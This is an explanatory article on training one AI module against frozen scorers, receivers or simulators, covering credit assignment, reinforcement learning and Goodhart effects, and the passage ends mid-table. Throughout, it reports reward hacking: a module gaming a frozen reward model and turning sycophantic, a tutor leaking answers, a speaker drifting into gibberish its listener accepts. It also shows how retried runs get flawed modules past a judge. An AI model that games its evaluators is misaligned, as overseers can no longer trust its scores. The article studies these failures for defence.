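# When an AI module is trained against frozen components: how it learns to exploit them, and what prevents it

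## What it means to train one module against frozen ones

Developers can improve an AI system built from several models by training one module against frozen components. They adjust that model's weights (the numbers that training changes) and leave the other models unchanged. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system a compound AI system and describes it as a graph in which each component works on the output of earlier ones. The components can be language models, search tools or older kinds of machine learning.

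Suppose a pipeline calculates people's taxes. A small model reads someone's tax profile and writes a few lines of advice. A larger commercial model reads both and calculates what the person owes. A checker compares the result with the correct figure and returns 1 or 0. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in roughly this way without changing the larger one.

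The small model is the *upstream module*, the component in training, whose output goes into another component. The larger model is a *frozen component*, a downstream model whose weights do not change while the upstream module trains. The *proxy score* is the checker's mark averaged over many tax profiles, which training maximises. The *true outcome* is what the proxy score stands for, measured independently of the frozen component. A designer has to decide what that outcome is. It could be correct tax figures, or sound advice that would help any competent reader, which can only be tested with a reader other than the frozen component.

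The proxy score and the true outcome can differ from the start of training. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trains a model to write prompts for a frozen task model, and it defines both quantities. The goal is high accuracy over all the questions in a task, but measuring that would take too much compute, so the reward is accuracy on the ten questions whose attempted answers the prompt-writer has just seen. A prompt that listed the answers to those ten would raise the reward but do little for accuracy on the whole task. That would be a shortcut, though it would not rely on any error of the task model. *Exploitation* here has a narrower meaning, which is a rise in the proxy score that comes from the frozen component's errors and not from a better true outcome. *Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy score still rises while the true outcome falls. It is best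 known from reward models, which developers train to score text as a human judge would.

### Which component should change?

Suppose the pipeline gets someone's taxes wrong. The advice may have been bad, the larger model may have ignored good advice, or the checker may have rejected a correct figure because of a stray currency sign. The credit-assignment problem is working out which part of a system is responsible for a good or bad result. It is hard partly because an error in one component can affect the components after it. Wu and colleagues describe a language model that misreads a query, so the search returns irrelevant documents and the later tools work on wrong inputs. The last component then produces nonsense even though it worked correctly.

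*EGL-SCA* (2026), a framework for agents that solve graph problems, uses a fixed order of checks to decide "which component should be updated". If the agent failed to parse the problem, the framework updates the agent's instructions. If the agent parsed the problem but chose an unsuitable tool, the framework updates the tool-selection step. If a suitable tool failed, the framework updates the tool's code. This is sensible where every stage produces a result that can be checked, but a paragraph of tax advice is not such a result. *SETA* (2026), a method for locating faults in systems such as a railway obstacle detector, also warns that blaming the first component to fail may be misleading.

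Automatic methods for identifying what caused a failure have performed poorly in tests. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 systems of cooperating language models, annotated with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Their best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Newer models still struggle. *ReCast* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash on going through such logs step by step, and their accuracies ranged from about 11% to 32% across two benchmarks, though larger models may do better. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a correct diagnosis. *ReplayRCA* (2026) credits a diagnosis if acting on it makes the failed run succeed, but that repair need not be made at the earliest cause of the failure.

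One can also measure the value of a component's output instead of guessing it. Wu and colleagues hold the earlier results fixed, run everything downstream several times and average the final scores. They have to keep re-estimating during training, because the same output can lead to a different final score once any downstream component changes. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) argues that finer credit assignment requires extra models, labels or runs and can still credit the wrong component.

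Freezing cuts through all of this. Write $x$ for the tax profile, $a$ for the advice, $M$ for the frozen model that answers and $S$ for the checker's mark. The value of a piece of advice is then

$$r(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(\cdot\mid x,a)}\left[S(x,y)\right],$$

the average mark over the answers $y$ that $M$ gives when it has that advice. While $M$ and $S$ stay fixed, $r$ stays fixed as well, and no estimate of it expires. Only one component can change, so every success and every failure becomes a lesson for that one.

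*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with a planner, an executor, a verifier and a generator that writes the final answer. All four start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, but the researchers train only the planner. They give every decision it makes in a run the same reward, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, because they consider scores for intermediate steps brittle. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, reports that separating the planner from the executor in training makes learning steadier and reduces the number of samples needed, but risks losing the synergy between components.

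Freezing the other modules settles which component to change, but not which one was at fault. If the generator botches a good plan, the planner still gets a reward of zero. Random errors roughly average out over many runs, but a systematic weakness in the generator does not, and the planner will learn to plan around it. That can be good engineering. For example, if a model slips on long sums, advising it to do the arithmetic in small steps makes more tax figures come out right. But advice that leads a model to phrase a wrong figure so that a lenient checker passes it also works around a weakness, and it earns the same reward.

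### Why developers freeze

Researchers often have no choice but to leave a model frozen. Companies offer many of the strongest models only through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text, and don't release the weights. The methods of Asawa and colleagues and of Singhal and colleagues need only this kind of access. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trainable model as a "training handle" for a large one that outsiders cannot train.

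Another reason to freeze a module is to save computation, although freezing saves less than one might expect. Labiad and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to suggest ideas to a frozen 32-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems. They didn't have to train the larger model, but they had to run it constantly. Each problem required 1,024 answers and 1,024 judgements of them before the small model could learn from it. Answering and judging took about 94% of the time in a training step.

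Another reason to freeze a model is to keep behaviour that someone has already checked. A model whose weights don't change cannot lose old skills, and Asawa and colleagues found that their frozen model's mathematics scores were essentially the same with a trained advisor as without one. But the check covers only the inputs on which somebody ran the model, and the upstream module learns to produce new ones.

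Some designers want *gradient isolation*, which means arranging training so that no learning signal passes between chosen components. They worry that a component that learns from the success of the whole system might, in the long run, come to serve the system's aims rather than do the narrow job its designer intended. This is an argument about incentives, and it has little direct experimental support. The nearest working mechanism is a stop marker in *TextResNet* (2026), a method that improves prompts by passing written criticism backwards through a system. If a component caused the failure itself, the marker stops criticism from going further upstream. Its purpose is more modest: to direct criticism to the component at fault. Freezing the downstream model isolates only that model. The upstream module still learns from the result of the whole pipeline, so freezing doesn't address a designer's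 worry about the upstream module's aims.

Freezing a model can also help prevent a kind of reward hacking (gaming the reward). In *QAgent*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) wanted a search agent that finds good documents for other models to use. In a case study of an agent that both searched and answered, they saw later training favour skill at using the documents over skill at finding them, which they say can become reward hacking. So they added a stage in which a frozen model answers from the retrieved documents, and rewarded the agent mainly for that model's answers. The agent could no longer earn that part of the reward by answering well itself.

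### Scorer, receiver, simulator

A frozen component can play three roles, and its mistakes matter differently in each.

A *frozen scorer* produces the reward itself. Labiad and colleagues use a language model to judge whether an answer matches the reference solution, because simple matching rules reject correct answers in an unexpected form. The price of that flexibility is that a judge can also accept wrong answers. How often it accepts a given wrong output is its *false-positive rate* on that output. (A checker that merely compares two numbers has no weights to freeze, but it can have loopholes as well.)

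A *frozen receiver* acts on the upstream module's output, as the larger model in the tax pipeline acts on advice. The danger is that the upstream module learns to send messages that get the right reaction only because of a quirk in that receiver, such as a phrase that happens to trigger careful work in one model and has no effect on another.

A *frozen simulator* is a learned model of an environment or design objective in which the upstream module trains. *Beyond Pipelines* gives the example of ZeroSearch, which trains a search agent with a language model in place of the search engine. This saves fees and removes much of the noise of live search. But the agent could learn queries that return useful pages from the language model and would find nothing on the real web.

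A model's role depends on how it is used. In the experiment by Labiad and colleagues, the same 32-billion-parameter model is the receiver when it solves the problems and the scorer when it judges the solutions under a separate prompt.

### How the training works

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward. The upstream module produces an output, the rest of the pipeline runs on it, and the result receives a numerical reward. The algorithm then makes outputs with high rewards more probable. It doesn't need to compute gradients through the frozen model, so query access is enough.

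Most of the systems above use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the module writes a group of $G$ outputs. The algorithm calculates the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the group's rewards, and gives an output with reward $R_i$ an advantage of

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-m}{s}.$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative one less probable, and clipping limits the size of each update. If the module writes eight pieces of advice and two lead to a correct answer, those two get an advantage of about +1.73 each and the six failures get about −0.58. If only one of the eight succeeds, it gets about +2.65, the largest advantage a success can get. On a question too hard for the pipeline, that one success may be an output that the scorer passed by mistake. If all eight do equally well, there is nothing to learn, so Singhal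 and colleagues removed questions whose result did not depend on the prompt. For some benchmarks, these made up as much as half of the training data.

*KL divergence* measures how far the trained module's outputs have moved from those of its starting point:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(o)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)}\right],$$

where $\pi(o)$ is the probability that the trained module writes output $o$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o)$ the probability that the starting module does. The unit is the nat. An unchanged module sits at zero, and one that writes only things it now finds ten times as probable as before sits at $\ln 10$, about 2.3 nats. Developers often subtract $\beta$ times this quantity from the reward, so that each further nat has to earn at least $\beta$ in extra reward. The penalty limits distance and takes no account of direction: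 a nat spent on better advice costs the same as a nat spent on fooling the checker. Li and colleagues include such a penalty. Singhal and colleagues set theirs to zero.

*Best-of-n selection* changes no weights. The module generates $n$ outputs, a scorer rates them, and the pipeline keeps the highest-rated one. This still optimises against the scorer, and the pressure grows with $n$. Labiad and colleagues note that if each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. The same formula applies to a judge's mistakes. A judge that accepts 1% of wrong answers, independently each time, will accept at least one of 16 about 15% of the time, and at least one of 128 about 72% of the time.

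### What a fixed target invites

Freezing is attractive because it keeps $r$ fixed, but it also keeps all of $r$'s errors fixed. In *co-training*, where developers update the upstream and downstream components together or in turns, a phrase that fools the downstream model may stop working after the next update. If the downstream model is frozen, the phrase keeps working for as long as training lasts, and each success makes the upstream module more likely to produce it again.

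*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that the incentive to exploit a helper model is high when the helper supplies the training signal and low when the trained system imitates examples. These ratings are FAR.AI's own judgement. The trained system need not intend to exploit the helper, since the "adversary" may be just the ordinary procedure that adjusts the system's weights. The article also describes a case in which researchers deliberately trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The program won 97% of its games against KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo.

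Labiad and colleagues wanted their module to give a frozen solver real help, and it seems to have done so. On a thousand hard problems, the solver's chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts rose from 19.0% to 39.2%. They then tested the trained module with a *held-out component*, a model that does the same job as the frozen one but was not used to train the module. This model, from a different family, improved from 26.2% to 34.3%, so the suggestions cannot have been tricks that worked only on the first solver. But the same judge marked every answer, so the test reveals little about whether the module had learned to exploit the judge. Even success with a held-out model doesn't prove that the help is real, because an exploit can transfer between models, as the attack on KataGo did to two other Go programs.

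Both projects trained one component against another model whose behaviour was fixed. One produced a program that wins by finding that model's mistakes, and the other produced a module that appears to give useful hints. It is therefore unclear whether freezing solves credit assignment or replaces it with a search for the frozen component's mistakes.

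## Working out what the upstream module is rewarded for

The first step in designing or reviewing this kind of training is to write the reward as a formula and mark where the frozen component enters it. In the tax pipeline, the frozen model writes the answers that the checker grades, but it doesn't judge them. If the designer replaced the checker with a frozen language model that rates how sound the advice looks, that model would produce the reward itself.

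The designer also has to write down what the reward is supposed to measure. Let $u(a)$ be the proxy score of an output $a$, and $v(a)$ its true value. The difference between them is the error $e(a)$, so

$$u(a)=v(a)+e(a).$$

The size of the error depends on what $v$ stands for. If $v$ is the correctness of this particular model's tax figures, the error is zero except where the checker makes a mistake. If $v$ is the advice's usefulness to any competent reader, advice that works only through a quirk of the frozen model has a large positive error, even though the pipeline and the reward are the same. A reviewer who doesn't know what $v$ stands for can't tell whether the module is exploiting anything.

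### Why maximising the score selects for error

Training raises $u$, and a point of error raises $u$ as much as a point of true value. Even harmless random error therefore accumulates in the outputs that score best. If $v$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then an output with score $u$ has an expected true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid u]=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}\,u.$$

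If the error's standard deviation is half that of the true value, then on average a fifth of a high score is error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. The problem is mild because the module still improves, though by less than its score does.

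The problem is worse if large errors are common enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analysed what happens when only outputs scoring above a threshold are kept and the threshold is raised repeatedly. They assumed that the error is independent of the true value. If large errors become rare fast enough and the true value has no ceiling, the average true value of the remaining outputs rises without limit. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are less rare, and the true value has a much lighter tail, the average true value falls back to the average for unselected outputs. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error, so it carries no information about quality.

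*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that selection can do harm. With some heavy-tailed errors, the score becomes negatively correlated with the goal among the top-scoring outputs. In the worst case it constructs, the expected true value goes to minus infinity, even though the error averages zero at every level of true value. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a "weak" regime, in which further optimisation is useless, from a "strong" one, in which it makes things worse.

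A small example shows how this can happen with a scorer that is almost always right. True values follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The score equals the true value, except that 1 output in 1,000 scores 6 and is worth −2. The module writes $n$ outputs and the pipeline keeps the one with the highest score. An ordinary output almost never reaches 6, so a faulty output wins whenever there is one in the batch. The chance that there is none is $0.999^n$. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, the winner's expected true value is approximately

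$$0.999^n\,m_n-2\,(1-0.999^n).$$

For $n=100$, $m_n$ is about 2.51 and $0.999^n$ about 0.905, which gives $2.27-0.19=2.08$.

| Outputs to choose from | Chance that a faulty output wins | Expected score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.84 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 4.99 | −0.07 |

The score rises all the way down the table. The true value peaks at about 2.09, with between 80 and 90 outputs to choose from, and by 1,000 the winner has a slightly lower true value than an output picked at random. Yet in a large random sample, the correlation between scores and true values would be about 0.97.

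Much of the damage occurs because the overrated outputs are also bad. If they were worth 0 instead of −2, the expected true value with 1,000 outputs to choose from would be about 1.19, still below the peak but much better than random. The errors in this example never exceed 8, so technically they aren't heavy-tailed. With ten billion outputs to choose from, a genuine output would almost certainly score above 6, and the true value would recover. But nobody will generate ten billion answers to a tax question, so a theorem about the limit is of little practical use here.

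During reinforcement learning, a module that writes eight outputs per question produces 1,000 outputs over 125 questions, so it can produce the faulty output without a single batch of 1,000. Once one of these outputs scores 6, training makes similar outputs more common.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that Starling, an open 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But they think that real errors probably depend on the true value, as in the example above, and their reassuring theorems don't cover that case.

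### What freezing stops and what it leaves open

Freezing keeps the downstream weights from changing, but the upstream module still learns how the downstream model responds to its output, which it can do through gradients or repeated queries.

Write $\theta$ for the upstream module's weights. If the module's output is a list of numbers that feeds straight into the frozen model, then

$$\nabla_\theta u=\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial u}{\partial a}.$$

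The last factor is the gradient of the score with respect to the frozen model's *input*. It measures how much the score changes when each number in the input increases slightly. Freezing the model does not change this factor. Attackers use the same gradient to build adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err.

*INTACT* (2026) trains a module this way. An encoder writes blocks of vectors that replace written reasoning steps in a frozen language model's input. Gradients pass through the language model, but only the encoder's weights change. In a later stage, the encoder is trained on whether the final answers are correct. The encoder doesn't exploit the language model here, but the gradients give it detailed information about which inputs change the model's output. With a less careful reward, it could use that information to exploit the model.

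A module that can only query the frozen model has to learn by trial and error, which is slower than following a gradient. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) trains a module called SEAM to write structured guidance for a frozen model that solves problems, and rewards each piece of guidance according to whether that model then succeeds. SEAM therefore learns what works on that particular model, which may not work on another.

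### Does one-sided learning make the relationship adversarial?

Some researchers would argue that freezing itself creates the problem, because only one side can learn. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) makes this argument for a two-player game between an attacker and a victim. If the victim's behaviour is fixed, the victim becomes part of the attacker's environment, and any weakness it has is a permanent feature of that environment. The game is then a single-player problem, which the attacker can use reinforcement learning to tackle without access to the victim's internals.

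A related argument comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce data that a discriminator can't tell from real data. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) observes that the best generator against a *fixed* discriminator produces just one output, the one that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. If $\theta_D$ are the discriminator's weights after it has responded to the generator's weights $\theta_G$, the generator's full gradient is

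$$\frac{df}{d\theta_G}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_G}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_D}\frac{d\theta_D}{d\theta_G},$$

where $f$ is the generator's loss. The last term captures the discriminator's reaction. When the generator starts to repeat itself, the discriminator marks that output down, and this discourages the collapse. Freezing the discriminator sets the term to zero. (Ordinary training of such networks leaves the term out as well, but there the discriminator at least gets its own update afterwards.)

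The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly argues that an evaluator of language models becomes less reliable as training moves the module's outputs away from the data the evaluator was trained on. It also warns that updating the evaluator has its own risk, because if the evaluator and module adapt closely to each other with nothing external to anchor them, both can settle on a shared shortcut that produces a high score but a bad result.

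The opposing view is that exploitation depends on whether the frozen component's output is a proxy for the true outcome. A robot learning to walk on a fixed floor also solves a single-player problem, but people don't generally worry that it is exploiting the floor. *Adversarial Policies* rewards the attacker for beating the victim, so the victim's mistakes count as success by design. If a frozen model's mistakes lower the reward instead, training pushes the upstream module to prevent them.

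*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) supports this view with a comparison in which an agent learns from a reward model frozen after pretraining, instead of from the reward it observes, which includes a bonus for undesired behaviour. This prevented reward hacking where the frozen model had already captured the true reward, but in environments where it hadn't, such as Absent Supervisor, the agent hacked the reward and its performance collapsed. Freezing still gave some protection, because a reward model that kept learning from the observed rewards would have learned to include the bonus.

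### Four ways to wire the reward

One can test these two views on four arrangements in which only the upstream module learns.

In the simplest arrangement, the frozen scorer's output is the whole reward. No other term depends on the true outcome, so the module gains from any error that raises its score. Both views predict exploitation here, and it does occur. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a "Hacker" to search for flaws in a frozen reward model. A Hacker that had learned to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although nothing rewarded it for that, so what a module learns from one flaw can spread to other behaviour. Ordinary training, which doesn't deliberately search for flaws, can have milder effects. In the continuous-control tasks of *Modification-Considering Value Learning*, the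 worst case was one training run in which the reward model predicted a return far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. The average effect over all runs was small and not statistically significant.

The incentive is different when the receiver is frozen but the outcome is checked independently, as in the tax pipeline and SEAM. If the check is accurate, the upstream module loses reward when the receiver makes errors. The module may learn odd phrasings that work only with this receiver, but the answers that earn reward are correct.

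However, the check doesn't cover side effects that nobody measures. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor on conversations with a fixed 8-billion-parameter student. After each conversation, the student answered the mathematics problem several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct answers. With this reward alone, the tutor raised the student's solve rate by 36.2 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for the untrained tutor. But it gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training.

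Whether that was exploitation depends on the aim. If the aim is correct answers, it wasn't, because the student did produce more of them. If the aim is a student who learns to solve problems, a language model that can copy an answer from the conversation is a poor substitute for a child who has to sit an exam. The formula looks safe because it compares every answer with the known solution, but under this second aim the student's answer is only a proxy for learning.

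To remedy this, the researchers subtracted a penalty whenever a language model judged that the tutor had leaked the solution or been unhelpful. A moderate penalty produced a much better tutor, which leaked in 10.6% of conversations and still raised the solve rate by 25.3 points. But the penalty adds a frozen scorer to a reward that previously had none, so the tutor can now gain by fooling that scorer. The researchers sensibly used a different model to count leaks in their evaluation.

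A third arrangement uses the receiver's confidence as the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) trained a teacher that sees a problem and its solution and writes an explanation. A fixed student model reads the problem and the explanation, and the reward increases with the probability that the student assigns to the correct solution. The true outcome is how well new students solve other problems after training on the teacher's explanations.

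The student assigns a high probability to the solution if the explanation leads to it, but also if the explanation simply contains it, because language models tend to repeat text they have just read. The researchers therefore subtracted another term, which compares the predictions of the teacher, which has seen the solution, with those of the student, which has seen only the problem, at every word of the explanation. This lowers the reward for steps that make sense only to someone who knows the solution. (The term is also a KL divergence, but it measures the distance between the teacher and the student, not between the teacher and its starting point.)

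They then trained a teacher without that term, and it learned to repeat the solution. Students trained on its explanations averaged 34.1 on three benchmarks in mathematics and science, below the 39.2 they scored with no such training. Students trained on explanations from the teacher with the full reward scored 49.5. The reward formula always contained the correct solution, but this didn't help because training maximised the student's confidence rather than a measure of what the student could do.

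In the repaired reward, the researchers also penalised the single most surprising step, because averaging surprise over the whole explanation lets a teacher hide a hard step by padding the rest. When they removed the penalties on extreme steps, the explanations grew to almost twice the length of those in a comparison set from the much larger DeepSeek R1. Students still reached 47.4, so the padding did only moderate damage.

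The last arrangement uses a frozen simulator. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review methods for designing things like proteins when experiments are too expensive to run during the search. A designer fits a model $f_\phi$ to $N$ past designs $x_i$ with measured results $y_i$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_\phi(x_i)-y_i\right)^2,$$

then freezes it and improves a design by moving repeatedly uphill on the model's prediction:

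$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x f_\phi(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Here the design itself plays the part of the upstream module's output. The fit constrains $f_\phi$ only near the designs in the dataset, and nothing in the update keeps the search there. It can move to a region without data and stop at a design that looks excellent because the model is wrong about it. Kim and colleagues call this objective hacking. Proteins make it especially likely, since changing a single amino acid can change a protein's properties abruptly. The true outcome enters this process only through old measurements, so the designer finds out about the error when someone makes the protein.

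These results suggest that one-sided learning is not enough to cause exploitation. Only the upstream module learns in all four arrangements, but the frozen model's errors raise the reward only where its output replaces a measurement of what the designer wants. One-sided learning still matters because it keeps those errors in place throughout training. The evidence is not conclusive, since the experiments used different tasks and models, and none compared a frozen downstream model with a learning one on the same task.

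### Incentive, ability and indirect pressure

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers a main system that developers train or check with the help of other models. It distinguishes the main system's *incentive* to exploit a helper model from its *ability* to do so. The incentive depends largely on how the reward is set up. The ability depends on computing power and on access to the helper, which can range from a rough idea of how it works, to being able to query it, to full knowledge of its weights. SEAM has query access, while INTACT's training procedure uses the frozen model's weights.

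The article's subjective ratings cover five ways to train or check an AI system.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit the helper | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work that they can't easily judge alone | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
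| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification, in which an imitation-trained model consults copies of itself and a new model learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, such as adversarial tests | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

High ability with low incentive gets a lower rating than medium ability with high incentive. This fits the evidence from the four arrangements, where most of the difference came from what was rewarded. Relying on low ability would be unwise anyway, because an attacker may not need to be sophisticated. In FAR.AI's attack on the Go program KataGo, an attacker that started from random play was winning decisively after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received. Against a hardened version of KataGo, it needed 6%. Go may be unrepresentative, and FAR.AI concedes that most research on adversarial examples concerns settings quite unlike the supervision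 of advanced AI.

An auditing tool that only evaluates a module, and contributes nothing to its reward, gives the module no direct incentive to fool it. But FAR.AI argues that some indirect pressure to fool the tool remains if developers use it to decide whether to abort a training run or change its settings. It compares this to researchers overfitting to a test set by choosing whichever method does best on it.

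The arithmetic is the same as for best-of-$n$ selection, except that the developer is selecting among whole training runs. Suppose every run produces a flawed module, and a frozen judge misses the flaw 10% of the time, independently in each run. A developer who adjusts the settings and retrains until a module passes, for up to 20 runs in total, has an 88% chance of getting a flawed module past the judge, even though the module never received a gradient or reward from it.

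This is a realistic worry because a laboratory will hesitate to throw away an expensive system after one failed check. Retries also give an attacker a chance to adapt. FAR.AI's attack on KataGo won only about 3% of its games when the researchers tried it unchanged on two other Go programs. But after a few games of trial and error, a human player on the team adapted the strategy and could frequently beat one of those programs.

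FAR.AI recommends isolating the main system from its helpers as far as possible. If the training signal doesn't need a helper, the main system shouldn't be able to query it, and developers shouldn't use its results for training. A reviewer therefore has to look beyond the reward formula. If developers used a frozen judge to choose which version of the module to keep, when to stop training or which settings to try next, they were also optimising against that judge, and its approval of the final module is weaker evidence than it appears.

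## Training a module to instruct a frozen receiver

When the frozen component is a receiver, training rewards any message that gets the right response from it, even one that would make no sense to a person or another model. This can lead to *semantic drift*, where the messages work on that receiver but their words no longer have their ordinary meanings.

### A speaker that only one listener understands

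Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, produced semantic drift in a setting small enough that they could diagnose it. In their reference game, a speaker model is shown three pictures of coloured shapes, told which one is the target, and writes a message of up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). A listener model reads the message and tries to pick the target. If the target is a red circle and another picture shows a red square, "the red shape" describes both, so the speaker needs a more specific message such as "the red circle".

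The listener turns each picture $i_k$ and the message $u$ into lists of numbers, $f(i_k)$ and $g(u)$. The probability it gives to picture $t$ depends on how well that picture's list matches the message's:

$$L(t\mid u)=\frac{\exp\left(f(i_t)^\top g(u)\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{3}\exp\left(f(i_k)^\top g(u)\right)}.$$

The speaker's loss is $-\ln L(t\mid u)$, where $t$ is the target. If the listener assigns the target a probability of 98%, the loss is about 0.02. If the listener can't distinguish the three pictures, it assigns each a probability of one third, and the loss is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10.

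Wang and colleagues first trained the listeners on correct captions and froze them. They then trained a speaker against one of the listeners, passing gradients through it to the speaker, and kept other listeners aside for testing. They also compared a vocabulary of the 15 tokens that the captions use with the roughly 51,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

| Vocabulary | Training listener, training games | Training listener, new games | Held-out listener, training games | Held-out listener, new games | Tokens related to shapes and colours |
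|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 99% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 98% | 94% | 37% | 36% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker scored 98% with its training listener and 37% with a held-out one, where chance is 33%. Almost none of its tokens related to shapes or colours. An ordinary test set would not have exposed the speaker's dependence on its training listener, because it still scored 94% on new games with that listener.

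Whether this was exploitation again depends on the designer's aim. If the aim was only for the training listener to pick the right picture, it was not, because the listener did. If the designer wanted descriptions that anyone could use, it was, because most of the score came from the listener's mistaken certainty about messages that describe nothing.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drift to the listener's overconfidence. A good listener would be confident when given a correct caption and would divide its probability evenly when a message contains nothing it has learned to interpret. Theirs stayed very confident on gibberish. With an even split, a meaningless message would have given the speaker a loss of 1.10, and only real descriptions would have lowered it. With an overconfident listener, some meaningless messages produce a loss as low as a good description does, and there are far more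 of them than good descriptions. If 15 of the 51,000 tokens are relevant, a token drawn at random has a 0.03% chance of being relevant.

The listener's reactions to the other tokens were probably arbitrary too. Those tokens hardly appeared in its training captions, so its response to them must have depended largely on its random initial weights. That would explain why a listener trained from different initial weights couldn't decode the messages.

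To repair this, the researchers replaced the single listener with the average of $n$ separately trained ones:

$$\bar{L}(t\mid u)=\frac{L_1(t\mid u)+\dots+L_n(t\mid u)}{n}.$$

Suppose three listeners read a meaningless message and each is 98% sure of a different picture. Averaging their predictions gives each picture a probability of one third, so the speaker's loss is again 1.10. On a real caption the listeners agree, and the loss stays near 0.02. As the researchers added listeners, the gap between training and held-out listeners closed. With 30 listeners, 48% of the speaker's tokens were relevant, up from 1%.

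They also tried dropout, a substitute that takes less compute. One listener reads each message several times, with random parts of the listener switched off each time. This improved neither the listener's confidence nor the speaker's results with held-out listeners, even at higher dropout rates. These variants of the listener all share the same weights, so they probably react to strange tokens in much the same way.

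The repair was only partial, since about half of the speaker's tokens were still irrelevant. Even relevant tokens may not form a correct description. Wang and colleagues point out that "red green shape" would count as fully relevant, and the repaired speaker tended to repeat itself. Calibration may not be the full explanation for the improvement, because a speaker that has to work with 30 listeners at once can't rely on the quirks of one, regardless of how their average responds to unfamiliar messages. The held-out listeners had the same design as the 30 and learned from the same kind of captions, so success with them doesn't show that a person would understand the speaker.

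### Advice that helps other models

Asawa and colleagues got much better results with commercial language models as receivers. In their version of the tax task, the larger model attempts the calculation, the small advisor comments on the attempt, and the larger model revises it.

The researchers trained the advisor on 75 tax profiles, with GPT-4.1 mini as the receiver, and tested it on 25 others. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% on its own, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with the trained one, so about half of the improvement during training came from removing the harm the untrained advisor did. The same trained advisor also raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a stronger receiver that had played no part in training, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set is very small (12 percentage points is three profiles), but an advisor that had learned a private code for GPT-4.1 mini would probably not have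 helped GPT-5.2 this much.

It is easier to see why the advice works in another of their experiments, in which they trained an advisor to help Gemini 2.5 Flash fix faults in a software library in fewer steps. The advisor earned no reward if the fault was left unfixed. The model needed an average of 19.1 steps without advice and 14.4 with the trained advisor, and it fixed 61.2% of the faults either way. In one case, the untrained advisor wrote a long plan with a speculative fix. After training, it told the model to look at the part of the program that handled statistics and supplied a command to find it.

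Singhal and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write one prompt for a whole task, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as the receiver. On a collection of logic puzzles, its prompts raised the receiver's average accuracy by 16.8 points, to 51.6%. Prompts written by the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol brought it to 44.8%.

Both groups tried other receivers. The table shows how much the trained module's help changed each receiver's score, in percentage points for taxes and puzzles. Translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, is scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with a reference translation.

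| Task | Receiver in training | Gain | Held-out receiver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
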